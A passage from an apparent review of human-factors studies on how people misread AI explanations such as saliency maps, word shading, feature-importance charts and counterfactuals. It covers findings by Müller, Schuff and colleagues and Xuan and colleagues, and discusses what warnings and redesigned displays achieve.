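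They cite Müller (2025), *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, in support. Müller ran three experiments with 33 people each. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten images in which a simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected near railway tracks. They learned from an instruction video that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. They then rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done this task.

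When the AI detected everyone, the mean rating was about 95. The table shows the mean ratings in the first experiment when the AI missed someone. For people who were hard to see, the further distances are 40 to 80 metres and more than 80 metres.

| Position of the missed person | Hard to see | In plain view |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, within 40 metres | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| In the train's path, further away | 56.9 and 62.3 | 45.7 |
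| Outside the train's path, within 40 metres | 68.6 | 63.7 |
| Outside the train's path, further away | 76.5 and 81.9 | 66.9 |

Participants rated the AI much lower for missing people in danger, although they knew it couldn't assess danger. The pattern was nearly the same in the other two experiments. The largest gap, between ratings of 36.3 and 81.9, may exaggerate the effect because distant people are smaller and participants may have forgiven the AI for overlooking them. When people were in plain view, which is a fairer test, missing someone in the train's path still lowered the AI's rating by about 20 points more than missing someone outside it.

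Müller concludes that participants may have shifted from the assigned task, detecting people, to the broader task of avoiding collisions. But they may instead have judged detection, as instructed, and reasonably given more weight to mistakes that could kill someone. In the first experiment, their written explanations mentioned correct detections and misses each in more than 60 percent of trials, and danger in only 7 percent. The study shows that people's own priorities influence how they rate an AI. It doesn't show that people misread which features the AI used, because the highlights marked detected people rather than relevant features.

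### The same colour on different words

More direct evidence of substitution comes from outside image recognition. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in red. The shading supposedly showed how important each word was to a model that classified reviews as positive or negative. Workers rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so nothing else about a word could indicate its importance.

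Shade influenced the ratings most by far, but workers also rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral words of the same shade. Schuff and colleagues see this as substitution, in which workers partly rated how important the word would be to themselves. One worker, puzzled by a highlighted full stop, wrote "I choose a 3, even though the AI coded it as red color". The effect of positive and negative words did not reappear in a later study with 60 people, where the shades came from Integrated Gradients, so it needs to be replicated.

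Word length affected the ratings in both of these studies and in another that used German sentences. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger red area. Giving more weight to larger areas is a mistake in shaded text, where each word has a single score, but it could help people read saliency maps, where a large region can contribute more than a small one of the same brightness.

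Workers also judged words relative to each other. A word with the same shade seemed less important when other words in the sentence were darker. If people read saliency maps the same way, a moderately relevant caption could seem unimportant beside a very bright object but decisive when the rest of the image is dark.

### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

People may also draw conclusions about something an explanation doesn't cover. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with 200 people in the UK. This study, too, was outside image recognition, and its models predicted disease risk from up to seven health measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index. Both models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, were simple enough for the explanations to describe them exactly, so unfaithful explanations can't account for people's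 errors.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it left out, so the correct answer to the second was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it shows | What it leaves out | Correct about what it shows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each measurement overall | Whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk | 68 |
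| Decision surface | How one person's result changes with two measurements | Whether these two matter most | 85 |
| Counterfactual | A change that would alter one person's result | Whether the changed measurements matter most | 53 |
| The model itself | The complete formula or decision tree | The combined impact of the measurements | 50 |

People were much worse at recognising what the explanations left out. Even with counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39 percent correctly answered "cannot infer", compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three answers. Like a saliency map without signs, the bar chart of feature importance doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against the prediction.

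People who drew an unsupported conclusion were often more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. The difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations. The difference may be partly due to the answer options, because people who are unsure have a reason to choose "cannot infer". But the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times out of eight compared with 1.88.

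Xuan and colleagues' study suggests that understanding what an explanation shows doesn't protect people from reading too much into it. They go further and conclude that explanations are more likely to mislead people when they are easy to understand, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Feature importance and decision surfaces were the easiest to understand, but people were not significantly worse at recognising the gaps in these than the gaps in the model itself, which was hard to understand. The link between being easy to understand and being misleading depends mainly on counterfactuals, which were hard to understand and less likely to mislead. Participants who understood more of what the explanations showed were also not significantly worse at recognising what was missing.

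### Where the mechanisms predict different errors

The three mechanisms overlap. When people fill in a missing detail, their own beliefs are an obvious source. Someone who knows that high blood glucose is a sign of diabetes may assume that a bar chart shows glucose raising the predicted risk. But the mechanisms can also lead people to misread the same map in different ways. An example is a map that accurately highlights snow when a classifier has relied on it to label a husky "wolf".

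| Mechanism | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| Comparing the map with one's own | Predicting "husky", because the highlighted snow resembles neither the map the person would draw for "husky" nor the one for "wolf" |
| Substitution | Saying that the snow didn't matter to the classifier, because it doesn't make an animal a wolf |
| Filling in | Accepting that the snow mattered, but adding that the classifier must have responded to its whiteness |

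A test in which people only predict the classifier's label could detect the first mistake but would not distinguish between the other two, because someone might correctly predict "wolf" and still be wrong about why the classifier chose it.

Earlier experiments limit how much each mechanism can explain. Most students in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment accepted that the classifier used snow, a feature they would never use themselves, though many had already suspected it. In Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, some workers rated the caption as more important than the cab. Under either projection or substitution, they should have rated the cab higher, because people recognise a cab by the car. The maps or the conspicuous lettering must have outweighed their expectations.

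The errors people made with Sixt and colleagues' computer-generated animals are also hard to explain by projection. Nobody has long-held beliefs about how to recognise these animals, yet people who saw concept explanations still misjudged which features mattered. They may have formed expectations during the instructions, but misunderstanding the display is a more likely cause.

### What warnings, training and better displays have achieved

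People often keep making these errors after being told about the limits of an explanation or an AI. Müller's participants knew that the AI couldn't judge danger. Müller and Klausing's participants had learned that concept images can be too similar, yet they didn't prefer varied backgrounds. In Yang and colleagues' 2021 study, the screen with examples and maps included a reminder that the robot sometimes makes mistakes, but people still predicted only 44 percent of its errors. None of these studies compared people with and without the instructions, so the instructions may have reduced the errors without eliminating them.

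Studies that did make this comparison found partial benefits. Tešić and Hahn's warning about correlation only partly stopped people from treating the factors in a salary prediction as ways to earn more. In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study, a warning about shortcuts lowered some ratings of the faulty model, but also some ratings of the normal one. Warnings can make people more cautious without making them better at telling justified conclusions from unjustified ones.

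General education may help a little. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people with more education were better at recognising both what the explanations showed and what they left out. A technical background and experience with similar studies were linked to better scores only on the first. These are correlations, and the study did not train anyone.

Practice alone can introduce errors. Over the 150 sentences in the first study by Schuff and colleagues, workers gave gradually higher ratings to words with the same shade. They received no feedback, so they could not learn what a given shade meant.

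Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing an explanation's limits is enough, because it leaves out too much to list. They propose combining explanations that fill each other's gaps. If people tend to infer from a decision surface that its two measurements matter most, a chart of feature importance could show them whether this is true. They did not test this. For images, the equivalent might be a signed map for each competing class, although people would then have to combine the maps correctly.

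A different display can correct some visual errors. In their third study, Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar above each word, which removed the effect of word length because long words no longer had a larger coloured area. They also tested shades adjusted to compensate for the errors they expected people to make. This removed the upward drift in the ratings but created a new distortion related to word length. Most of the other effects remained with both displays. People still judged each word by its rank within the sentence, even though the researchers had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to prevent this.
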